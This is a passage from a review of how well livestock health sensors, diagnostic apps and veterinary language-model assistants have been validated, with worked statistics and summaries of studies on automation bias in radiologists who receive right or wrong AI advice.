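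Errors become expensive if the farmer lets the alerts divert milk automatically. On the Lely farms, diverting milk based on the monitor list would have discarded milk from about 276 of 1,998 healthy cows. Milk from 17 of the 78 cows with mastitis would still have gone into the tank.

The study provides little evidence about severe illness. Of the 239 cases, 212 were mild, with abnormal milk and no other signs, and only three cows had signs such as fever or loss of appetite. The analysis also excluded 37 cows that no robot had milked for more than 24 hours. Some of these may have been too ill to walk to the robot, and Bausewein and colleagues warn that a farmer who relies on the robot could find such a cow too late. The researchers recruited herds from lists the manufacturers supplied and required regular maintenance, so neglected robots may do worse.

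### Alerts before calving on five UK farms

Other tools are meant to predict illness before it starts. Cook (2023), in *Association between Prepartum Alerts Generated Using a Commercial Monitoring System and Health*, tested an alert from CowManager, an ear tag that uses ear movements to estimate how long a cow spends eating and chewing the cud. The software adds the two times together each day and issues an alert if the total for a pregnant cow that is no longer being milked falls more than one standard deviation below the herd average. Because the rule compares each cow with her herdmates, it can flag some cows even when the whole herd is well.

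Cook applied the rule to stored data from five UK herds before the feature went on sale, so the farmers never saw these alerts. The farms' records showed which of the 986 cows were treated for mastitis, womb disease or metabolic disease in the first 21 days after calving.

| | Treated | Not treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert before calving | 162 | 220 | 382 |
| No alert | 150 | 454 | 604 |
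| Total | 312 | 674 | 986 |

The software alerted for 38.7% of the 986 cows, and Cook reports an accuracy of 62.5%. The prediction matched the outcome for 616 cows, of which 162 were treated after an alert and 454 had neither an alert nor treatment. A program that never issued an alert would have been more accurate, at 68.4%, because 674 of the cows went untreated.

The alert still had some predictive value. Of the cows with an alert, 42.4% later needed treatment, compared with 24.8% of the others. That difference might justify watching cows with an alert more closely after calving, but not watching the others less, because nearly half of the treated cows had no alert. Cook likewise recommends monitoring all cows equally carefully.

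The paper reports a sensitivity of 42.4% and a specificity of 75.2%, but its own counts show that these figures are mislabelled. The first is the share of alerts followed by treatment, and the second is the share of cows without an alert that stayed untreated. The actual sensitivity was 51.9% (162 of 312) and the actual specificity was 67.4% (454 of 674). Anyone comparing products by published sensitivity would get the wrong number for this one.

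Treatment is also an uncertain measure of illness. After adjustment for the cow's age group, calving season and alert status, the odds of treatment on one farm were about three times those on another. The odds for cows with an alert were only 1.8 times those for cows without one. The farms may have had different amounts of disease, but they may also have treated or recorded it differently.

The ear tag affected which cows were treated. All five herds used its alerts after calving, along with a daily visual check, to find sick cows. A cow that always eats less than her herdmates could set off one alert before calving and another afterwards, and be treated because of the second. The first alert would then appear to have predicted a disease when it had only predicted the second alert.

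The study may also understate the tool's accuracy. Cows with an alert gave about 1.9 kg less milk a day in the fourth week after calving, even after Cook allowed for treatment. Cook suggests that some had mild disease that nobody noticed, in which case some of the 220 apparently false alerts were correct. Cook works for the company World Wide Sires and recruited the herds from a customer database. These herds were better managed than average, so the results may not apply to ordinary farms.

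### Cameras and microphones

Lameness is harder to verify than mastitis. The usual reference standard is a trained person who watches a cow walk and scores her gait, and trained people disagree. Suppose two scorers watch 100 cows and each calls 20 of them lame, but they agree on only 12 of the lame ones. They also agree that 72 cows are sound, so they agree on 84 in total. Two people who each picked 20 cows at random would agree on 68 on average. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

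kappa = (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose a camera system reproduces the first scorer's judgements exactly. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 100% when tested against that scorer, but 60% (12 of 20) and 90% (72 of 80) when tested against the second. A developer who uses the same person's labels for training and testing therefore measures how well the camera copies that person. A more informative test would use several scorers, none of whom labelled the training data, and report how well they agree with each other and with the camera.

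The review *Precision Technologies to Address Dairy Cattle Welfare* describes active research on sensors for lameness. But when Stygar, Gómez and colleagues (2021) searched the market for dairy cattle sensors in spring 2020 for *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies*, they found only ten camera products, none of which scored lameness. Seven measured body temperature, two assessed body condition (how fat or thin a cow is) and one monitored feeding.

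Cameras may suit mastitis better, because visible changes in the milk are part of the definition of a clinical case. Bausewein and colleagues recommend exploring cameras that inspect the first milk from each teat and note that cameras already assess foot health in poultry. A camera trained only to find clots could miss watery milk, which also counts as abnormal.

Sound systems have a different weakness. They usually monitor a group, so they can indicate that something is wrong in a pen but not which pig is affected. For coughing, a group-level alert may be enough if the farmer would medicate the whole group anyway. *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production* lists STREMODO, a microphone system that detects pigs' stress calls during handling. STREMODO's developers took part in its only validation trial outside the original herd, and the product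 was not on sale.

A cough detector also needs two separate accuracy tests, one for whether it counts coughs correctly and one for whether those counts indicate disease. People can check the counts by listening to recordings, but the recordings do not show whether the pigs had pneumonia or were breathing dusty air. A system that counts coughs almost perfectly could therefore still be a poor guide to treatment.

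### How many products have external validation

Counts of validated products can include sensors that were tested for measuring a behaviour but not for detecting a disease. Stygar and colleagues found 129 sensor products for dairy cattle on sale from 67 companies, excluding those used only for breeding or to predict calving. They found peer-reviewed tests on herds not used in development for only 18 of the products (14%).

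Accuracy tests covered 30% of movement sensor products, compared with 10% of cameras, 8% of weighing systems, 8% of milk sensors and 7% of boluses. Some groups had so few products that these percentages represent only one camera, one bolus and two milk sensors.

These tests varied in quality. Two-thirds of the 42 papers in the review reported tests on research farms, where conditions are easier to control. In 14 papers, at least one author had helped to develop the technology or worked for the company that sold it. Stygar and colleagues call this external self-validation, because people connected to the technology tested it on new herds.

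The results were best for lying, standing and cud chewing. Tools for detecting mastitis or scoring body condition were in the lower performance group because they missed at least one of the reviewers' cut-offs, such as 90% for sensitivity and specificity or 0.81 for kappa. Every movement sensor on the market list offered health alerts, but a collar can count as validated because it measures cud chewing accurately, even if nobody has tested whether its alerts identify sick cows. For buyers interested in disease detection, the 14% figure is probably too high.

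The count also omits some tests. The reviewers searched only for papers in English, and a company may have tested a product well without publishing the results. Their search ended in May 2020, so it misses later tests and products.

### The 2026 audit of veterinary AI products

*A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) examined what companies tell vets about AI products before a purchase. In one week of November 2025, Brundage searched the exhibitor lists of three North American veterinary conferences, business databases, app stores and Google. The search found 71 products that performed clinical tasks. Of these, 47 were language tools, such as chatbots that suggest diagnoses and programs that write up consultations. Another 19 analysed images such as X-rays, and five had specialised uses such as cancer medicine.

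Brundage saved a copy of each company's website and scored it on 25 items, including the source of the training data, the sensitivity and specificity, the use of a separate test set and the known ways the product fails. Claims such as "world-class accuracy" earned no credit. A percentage counted only if the company also gave supporting evidence, such as a sample size, a confidence interval or a reference to a study.

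The average score was 6.4%, and 45 of the 71 companies disclosed none of the items. Imaging products did better than language products. Seven of the 19 imaging companies cited peer-reviewed evidence or gave accuracy figures, five described an independent test set, and three reported confidence intervals. Among the 47 language products, one company met each of the first two criteria and none reported confidence intervals.

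Only one of the 71 companies disclosed the species, breed, age and sex of the animals in its training data. The paper calls the failure to disclose these details "universal", despite the one exception. A farm vet may therefore not know whether the developers used any data from cattle.

Published evidence may also cover only part of a product. Brundage describes imaging companies that cite a good study of one finding, such as fluid around the lungs, while selling software they claim can detect dozens of others. Similarly, if the only published test of a dairy collar covers cud chewing, it doesn't show how accurate the collar's health alerts are.

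The audit measures disclosure, so a product with a score of zero could still be accurate. Brundage looked only at documents available without a purchase, a sales meeting or a confidentiality agreement, so companies may hold better evidence than the scores suggest. One person did all the scoring, although rescoring 14 products a week later gave nearly identical results. The search focused on products for vets in North America and had no category for farm sensors, so the audit's percentages do not apply directly to milking robots or ear tags.

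## Accuracy tests of diagnostic programs and language models

Unlike sensor alerts, diagnostic programs and language models name a disease or a treatment, so testing their accuracy requires knowing what the animal had or what the right advice would have been. Most of the studies below used a substitute for this knowledge, such as a student's diagnosis or a written reference answer.

### Programs that rank diseases by probability

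The simplest tool of this kind fits on a laminated card. *Diagnosis of Cattle Diseases Endemic to Sub-Saharan Africa* describes a grid of eight diseases and 16 signs, in which each cell holds a weight from 1 to 4 or is blank. The weights came from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. For each disease, the user adds the weights for the signs they observe, and the disease with the highest total is the most likely diagnosis. Totals of 11 and 9 rank two diseases but don't give the probability of either, so the user can't compare them with a treatment threshold.

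In *Expanding access to veterinary clinical decision support in resource-limited settings*, Yusuf, Hillman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 decision-support tools, nine of them for animals. They recommended Bayesian programs, which calculate the probability of each disease, for places with few vets. Such places often lack the patient records that other methods learn from, but local experts can estimate how often each disease causes each sign. Handbooks can also supply some of these figures, although the handbook figures may not fit local conditions.

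The review's main livestock example is VetAfrica-Ethiopia, a phone app from the Glasgow firm Cojengo. Beyene, Eshetu and colleagues (2017) report in *Assisting differential clinical diagnosis of cattle diseases using smartphone-based technology* that 17 experienced vets at Addis Ababa University chose the app's 12 diseases through a Delphi exercise in May 2014. They picked diseases that were costly or had confusing signs. According to a later study of the app, *A Smartphone-Based Application Improves the Accuracy, Completeness, and Timeliness*, the user marks each of 16 signs as present or absent and can add others. The app then lists the possible diseases in order of probability.

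An example with two diseases, two signs and invented figures shows the calculation. Suppose experts estimate that 90% of cattle with contagious bovine pleuropneumonia (CBPP), an infectious lung disease, have a cough and 10% have a swollen throat. For pasteurellosis, a bacterial infection, they estimate 60% and 50%. A cow has a cough but no swollen throat.

1. For CBPP, multiply the share with a cough by the share without a swollen throat: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
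2. For pasteurellosis, the same calculation gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
3. If the two diseases are equally common, divide each result by their sum. CBPP has a probability of 0.81/1.11, or 73%, and pasteurellosis has 27%.
4. If pasteurellosis is three times as common in the area, multiply its 0.30 by three. It now leads by 0.90 to 0.81, with a probability of 53%.

The experts therefore have to estimate how common each disease is as well as how often it causes each sign. The multiplication also assumes that, among cattle with the same disease, one sign is no more likely when another is present. The method is called naive Bayes because of this assumption. Suppose the user also records fast breathing, and every cow with a cough breathes fast. The second sign adds no information, but the program multiplies by 0.9 and 0.6 again, and the probability of CBPP in step 3 rises from 73% to 80%.

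Fifteen final-year veterinary students tried the app on 928 sick cattle at 13 public clinics. Beyene and colleagues compared the app's top-ranked disease with each student's own diagnosis. The two matched in 21 of the 25 cases (84%) that students diagnosed as babesiosis, a tick-borne blood infection, but in only 45% of trypanosomiasis cases and 30% of pasteurellosis cases. In another 29 cases, the student's diagnosis was a close second on the app's list.

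These figures measure agreement between the app and the students, because the researchers did not compare either diagnosis with a laboratory result. The student may have been wrong when the two differed, and both may have been wrong when they matched. According to the later study, the app shows its list before the user enters a diagnosis. If the students worked in that order, some may have followed the app, which would have raised the match rate.

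The results also depended on who used the app. Three of the students worked at the same clinic in Bishoftu, yet the odds of a match were about seven times higher for one of them than for another, after adjustment for the diagnosis and the app's stated probability. They may have recorded signs differently, and the app bases its diagnosis only on the signs entered.

A different kind of error occurs when an animal's disease is not on the list, because Bayes' rule divides the full 100% probability among the listed diseases. In the worked case, a cow with lungworm, which also causes coughing, would still appear 73% likely to have CBPP. VetAfrica's list covered about 70% of the cases in the study. It left out lumpy skin disease, lungworm and foot-and-mouth disease, which together made up about one case in ten.

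The app has an "other" category for diseases outside its list, but it often failed to use it. Students recorded such a disease in 281 cases, and the app ranked "other" first in 118 of them (42%). In the remaining 163, it ranked a listed disease first. The later study describes a version that covers 15 diseases, which should help, although the students diagnosed just over 70 diseases.

Beyene and colleagues concluded that such apps can help less experienced staff to diagnose disease. Their study had no comparison group without the app, so it couldn't show whether the app improved diagnoses. One author worked for Cojengo. Yusuf and colleagues call the app "highly effective", but they also report that none of the studies of animal tools in their review described a validation study or demonstrated better diagnosis or treatment, so little is known about how well these programs work.

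### A language model with a library of goat articles

A Bayesian program can name only the diseases on its list. A language model can write about any disease or drug, including ones it has invented. Developers use retrieval-augmented generation to reduce this risk. Han, Liu and Norton (2025), in *Towards an AI-based knowledge assistant for goat farmers based on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built an assistant of this type around Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model. Its library was Capripedia, a collection of 125 expert articles on goat farming. The assistant works as follows:

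1. The developers cut the articles into short passages.
2. A separate program, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a farmer asks a question, the same program turns it into numbers too.
4. The search scores each passage for the words it shares with the question and for similarity of meaning, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A passage about "scour" can therefore match a question about diarrhoea.
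5. The language model receives the three best passages along with the question, and writes an answer.
6. If no passage scores well, or the farmer asks for the latest research, the assistant also searches the web.

Language models often misread tables and diagnostic flowcharts, so the developers used a larger model to turn table rows into sentences and wrote out 58 complete paths through five expert flowcharts. If a farmer reports only that a lamb has diarrhoea, the assistant should ask how severe it is, how long it has lasted and what other signs the lamb has before suggesting a cause.

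Goat-health experts wrote 86 test questions. Han and colleagues ran each version of the assistant three times and averaged the results.

| Version of the assistant | Average over five topics | Disease questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| With passages from the articles | 69.7% | 80.0% |
| With tables and flowcharts as text | 77.5% | 86.7% |
| With web search as well | 84.2% | 91.2% |

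The best disease score is encouraging, but it comes from only 15 questions. If the assistant got 14 of them right, its true accuracy could be from about 68% to nearly 100%. On ten questions that the library did not cover, the assistant scored 50% without web search and 60% with it.

In this test, a program compared each answer with a reference answer and counted it as correct if the similarity score was at least 0.85, a cut-off the researchers chose after checking 200 examples by hand. Similarity is a weak test of medical advice, because "give 5 ml daily" and "give 50 ml daily" are nearly the same sentence. The method can also penalise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. This may explain part of the model's very low score without the library, since passages from the articles would have brought its wording closer to the reference answers.

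Han and colleagues examined 16 errors that recurred across the three runs of the version without web search. Eight answers left out something important, three contained false or unsupported statements, two were plausible but missed the point of the question, and three were acceptable but fell just below the cut-off. Han and colleagues attribute the false statements to poor web results, although this version did not search the web. The analysis covered only answers that the scoring program had marked wrong, so it could not reveal dangerous answers that had passed.

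Retrieval may matter less for stronger models. Liu, Yang and Hostens (2025) report in *Evaluating Small Language Models for Agentic On-Farm Decision Support Systems* that GPT-5 had far fewer misconceptions about dairy science than GPT-4, which reduced the need for retrieval. They give no figures for this comparison.

Kim, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *PETQA*, tested 18 models on Korean pet owners' questions and also found that neither retrieval nor further training improved the answers consistently. Without either, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, had the best factual score on text questions, at 0.57 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers by comparing them with vets' replies. An expert checked 100 of the pairs of questions and vets' replies and judged 85 correct.

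### Small models that run on the farm

Most large language models run on a company's servers, which is a problem for farms with poor internet connections or owners who don't want to share their records. Liu and colleagues therefore tested 20 small models that were available in October 2025. They ran the models on a single cloud-based graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, which stood in for a farm computer.

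The researchers built a system in which one model runs several assistants. A supervisor reads the farmer's question and sends it to an assistant that searches the dairy literature, searches the web, queries a farm database or runs a model of future milk yield. Seventeen of the 20 candidates failed a five-question screening test or could not run properly on the hardware. The other three then answered 30 questions, with these results:

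| Model | Correct answers | Average time per literature question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 27 of 30 | 58 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, compressed | 19 of 30 | 186 seconds |
| Qwen-8B, compressed | 12 of 30 | 207 seconds |

Qwen-4B performed best even though it was the smallest of the three models. The compressed Qwen-8B writes out its reasoning before answering, which slowed it down without making it more accurate. Liu and colleagues suspect that compression harmed its reasoning on this processor.

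All three models performed poorly on questions about one of the two farm databases, which stores each cow's history as nested records. Even Qwen-4B answered only three of five correctly, while the much larger LLaMA-70B, running on cloud hardware, answered the same questions reliably. Such errors could matter for food safety if a farmer asked which cows were still in a withdrawal period. The test's six categories did not include diagnosis or treatment, so the score of 27 out of 30 measures skill at finding information and handling records. The researchers also tailored the instructions to each finalist, and each category had only five questions.

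### VetScore and the weight of an error

A plain accuracy score treats a wrong publication year and a wrong drug dose as equal mistakes. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scoring method that gives dangerous claims more weight. Two of the four authors work for PrimVeterinary, and the test questions came from the company's question-answering system for vets.

VetScore splits an answer into segments, usually about a sentence long, and keeps each segment's citations. A language model then breaks each segment into separate claims. For example, "a 2021 trial cured most calves with 10 mg/kg by injection" contains claims about the year, the result, the dose and the route.

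Next, a language model decides whether the quoted excerpts support each claim, yes or no. In a separate step, it rates from 1 to 5 how much harm could follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. The rating ignores whether the claim is actually correct. VetScore raises the rating to the power of 2.426 to get a weight, so ratings of 1 to 5 have weights of about 1, 5.4, 14.4, 28.9 and 49.6. The authors chose the exponent so that a claim with the highest rating would weigh as much as one claim at each of the other four levels put together. The final score is

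score = 1 − (weight of unsupported claims) / (weight of all claims)

Suppose an answer contains a dose rated 5, a route rated 3 and a publication year rated 1. The score is 98% if only the year lacks support and 24% if only the dose does. Counting the share of supported claims would give 67% in both cases.

To test the method, Kartáč and colleagues collected answers to 67 questions from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Veterinary students, recent graduates and practising vets rated 4,986 claims from those answers, with three people rating each claim. They agreed fairly well on whether an excerpt supported a claim (0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less well on potential harm (0.46), so any set of harm weights reflects judgements on which professionals differ.

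VetScore's ratings tracked the human ones reasonably closely. The best correlation was 0.78 for support, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, and 0.76 for harm, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Weighting by harm helped most when the researchers added up the unsupported harm in a segment. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the correlation with human raters was then 0.74, compared with 0.67 without the harm ratings. The weighting did not improve the percentage score in the formula above (0.76 with it and 0.77 without). VetScore may therefore be more useful for flagging risky passages than for ranking answers by percentage.

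The study also found large differences in how faithfully models quoted their sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source word for word in 93% of its excerpts, and nearly all the others were faithful paraphrases or differed only in formatting. Mistral Small 4 matched the source exactly in 42% of its excerpts and fabricated more than 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the excerpts that did not match, including its own, and was right on 89% of a sample the researchers checked by hand.

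VetScore checks whether an answer follows from its citations, so a claim that repeats an outdated paper will pass. It also does not penalize omissions, which were the most common error in the goat assistant. The questions reflect what PrimVeterinary's users ask, and the authors warn that many species are underrepresented. A good result on this dataset may therefore be weak evidence that a model gives good advice about sheep.

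### Doses, withdrawal periods and stated confidence

For food animals, the most serious errors are wrong drug doses and withdrawal periods. The goat, dairy and VetScore studies did not measure how often models make these errors, and their scoring methods could miss them.

The volume to inject is the animal's weight times the dose per kilogram, divided by the concentration of the product. In an invented example, a 600 kg cow needs 10 mg/kg of a drug that comes as a 200 mg/ml solution, so the correct volume is 30 ml. If the model uses the data sheet for a 100 mg/ml version of the drug, it will recommend 60 ml, twice the correct dose. Checking the concentration against the cited data sheet would miss this error, because the model copied the figure correctly from the wrong sheet.

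The same kind of mistake can occur with withdrawal periods. Each period applies to a particular product, species, dose and route, and the periods for milk and meat can differ. A suitable test would check whether each answer exactly matches the data sheet authorised in the farmer's country. It should count periods that are too short separately from those that are too long, because a period that is too short can leave residues in food, while one that is too long wastes milk.

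A model's confidence needs its own test, such as the reliability curves described earlier. The language-model studies above scored answers but did not test whether those given with more confidence were more often right. A rough comparison is possible for the Ethiopian app. In Beyene and colleagues' statistical model, a top diagnosis with a stated probability of 90% had about 1.7 times the odds of matching the student's diagnosis as one with 50%. If the probabilities were well calibrated and the students always right, the odds would be nine times as high. The app may be better calibrated than this difference implies, because some students were surely wrong and the statistical model also adjusted for the diagnosis and the student. Even so, the result suggests that users should not take the app's percentages at face value.

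### Two services in use

The International Livestock Research Institute (ILRI) in Nairobi has a chatbot, built with the Kenyan startup Fahamu AI, that answers questions on animal health. ILRI is part of CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres. According to CGIAR's *AI-powered chatbot boosts livestock disease management*, the chatbot searches mainly CGIAR's own scientific publications and links each answer to the passages it is based on. Users can rate answers with stars and read other people's questions.

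ILRI held a user workshop on 9 December 2025, during the chatbot's early pilot. Participants couldn't trace the source of some answers, which cited only a "document excerpt" with no title or author. The chatbot also gave high relevance scores to passages that had little to do with the question, and some of the passages were unintelligible, mostly when people deliberately asked about unrelated topics. It always returned five passages, and participants wanted only those above a relevance threshold. They also asked for private accounts, follow-up questions and separate settings for scientists and farmers.

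This is useful evidence about the design, and CGIAR deserves credit for publishing the complaints. But the account gives no accuracy figures and does not name the language model. A vet could use a traceable source to check an answer, but a herder with a sick camel may not have the time or training to read a research paper.

Silo Fortune makes much larger claims for its Indian service, Gau Swastha. ABP Live's *AI Platform Lets Farmers Diagnose Cattle Diseases Using Just a Smartphone Photo* says that a farmer can photograph a cow from the side, answer a few questions about her signs and receive an assessment in about 30 seconds. The service screens for 33 diseases and suggests treatment. It also estimates the cow's weight from the photo to help calculate the dose, so an error in the weight would carry over into the dose. The article is promotional copy, and its figures are the developer's claims.

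According to the article, Silo Fortune tested the system on more than 7,000 cattle over ten months, and 26 government veterinary clinics in the state of Karnataka use it. The article does not report sensitivity, specificity or how many of the cattle were sick. Even if all 7,000 had been ill and the 33 diseases equally common, there would have been only about 210 cases of each, and many diseases probably had far fewer. Licensed vets review the diagnoses and correct errors, but their judgments are not an independent reference standard if they start from the program's answer.

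Research on pets gives some reason to doubt diagnosis from photos alone. *VetClaw* (Hasan, AlSobeh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, two models that can interpret images, on two public collections of pet photos. The models named the right condition in 32% to 52% of cases from the photo alone, and in 72% to 94% when they also had a written description of the signs. In two of the four comparisons, the models did better with the description alone than with both, and one scored 100%. The authors acknowledge that the descriptions may have given away the answers.

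Neither model had special training for the task, whereas Silo Fortune says it trained its system on 40,000 labelled cattle images. Gau Swastha could therefore do considerably better than these models. To find out, vets would need to examine a sample of cattle without seeing the program's diagnosis, use laboratory tests where the signs are ambiguous, and report the results for each disease.

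## Experiments on how people use right and wrong advice

To find out how advice changes decisions, researchers vary the advice and compare what people decide. No published experiment appears to have given vets or veterinary students deliberately wrong advice from a machine. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, a review from October 2026, still lists comparisons of unaided and AI-assisted reading as future work. It is less certain that nobody has run a wrong-advice experiment with farmers. The causal evidence on wrong advice therefore comes from human medicine, mostly radiology. The closest veterinary study concerned dogs and relied on mistakes the tool made on its own.

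### Veterinary radiologists and a tool's own mistakes

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An image model that Mars was considering using gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the image and the model's output together. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the output, and could then change it.

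The reference standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists, and the researchers favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed. The first two rows of the table cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

| | Saw output at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
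| Flagged findings they marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Images for which they called the output useful | 36% | 17% |

Both groups did much worse when the model was wrong, but the model may not have caused the whole drop. It probably made its mistakes on harder images, which people misread too. The four-point gap between the groups is a better measure of the effect of seeing the output early, but with so few radiologists it could be due to chance.

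Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance here, because findings were so rare that marking every one absent would have scored 93%, more than either group and almost as much as the model (94%). The model raised fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging 6% of absent findings compared with 8% and 9% for the two groups, but it missed slightly more of the findings that were present.

Reassuringly, when the model flagged a finding that needs immediate care, the two groups marked it as present about equally often (67% and 65%). Seeing the output early made more difference for less urgent findings (76% and 65%). The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs repeating. The radiologists also had only a single view of each dog and no history, and they knew that no treatment depended on their answers.

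### What wrong advice does to doctors

To isolate the effect of a mistake, experimenters have to plant one. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from an AI system. Of the 40 suggestions in the main test, 12 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the accuracy of each group:

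| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a supervisor who checked only those cases could not have told a novice from an expert. When the suggestion was wrong, even the experts were wrong more often than right. These figures compare accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have rated the mammograms alone.

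AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study in which ten readers went through 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial detection tool. The tool missed 14 of the cancers, and on those cases the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. This is an omission error, because the readers overlooked many cancers they had found alone when the tool did not mark them.

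False marks reduced accuracy less than missing marks did. On the 14 healthy cases where the tool wrongly marked something, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. They seem to have found it easier to dismiss a wrong mark than to notice a missing one. Eye tracking also showed that they looked slightly less at the missed cancers (0.44 fixations a second, down from 0.47). That drop is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so reduced looking probably explains only part of the fall.

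Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomized trial of doctors diagnosing written cases with ChatGPT-4o. The trial's report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares doctors who received faulty recommendations with doctors who received error-free ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the faulty advice misled doctors even though all had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level.

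Other studies have also found that inexperienced people are more vulnerable to wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap, and answered again. Correct feedback raised accuracy about as much among students (13.0 percentage points) as it did overall (13.4), but wrong feedback lowered it twice as much among students (9.6 points, compared with 4.8 overall).

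Inexperience can also lead people to reject good advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested doctors and students on diagnosing ear infections, using a pretend tool that was right 86% of the time. Students were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the tool was right, followed by the least experienced doctors.

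The most dramatic figures come from one of the smallest studies, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It reports that when the tool was wrong, trainees were right in 0% of cases and fully trained clinicians in 67%. The percentages imply that trainees got none of four decisions right and clinicians got four of six. Both groups were highly confident whether or not the tool was right.

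### Right advice that makes little difference

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. AI predictions also did not help on average in a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (paper revised November 2025).

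Tools have done better in routine use. A Swedish trial randomized more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was the same in both groups. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, a tool led junior doctors to change 4.1% of their diagnoses from wrong to right and 1.5% from right to wrong. Experiments with planted errors measure the damage from each mistake, but not whether a tool helps more than it harms overall.

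### Explanations and uncertainty displays

A remedy should improve calibrated reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, and not just increase agreement with the tool. A good test therefore reports separately how people used right advice and how they used wrong advice.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column gives ranges because the results varied with whether the reasons given for a wrong diagnosis were right or wrong.

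| Format of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify errors, but their results support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. They accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning, and GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote its reasoning out. Radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis 94% of the time even when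 the reasoning behind it was wrong, which suggests they were not checking the steps closely.

GPT-4 made only four errors in the step-by-step format, so the 30% figure could change with different cases. The result for ranked lists matters for livestock because the Ethiopian cattle app presents its diagnoses that way. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses. This would be a particular problem with a program that leaves out common diseases.

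Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model, reduced the errors people made when advice was wrong the most. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: unaided, with AI ratings, and with both ratings and heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the rating before making their own decision, they followed 36.1% of the altered ratings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

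The heatmaps may not explain all of the improvement. They always came in the last round, when the radiologists were seeing the mammograms for the third time and had already worked with the faulty ratings. If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original ratings, the radiologists could also have spotted some of the altered ratings because they didn't match the heatmaps. A genuine mistake by the model would not create that mismatch. In the X-ray study with students, wrong feedback reduced accuracy even though participants had a heatmap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This is consistent with the used-car experiment described earlier, in which explanations made people agree more but did not help them spot more mistakes.

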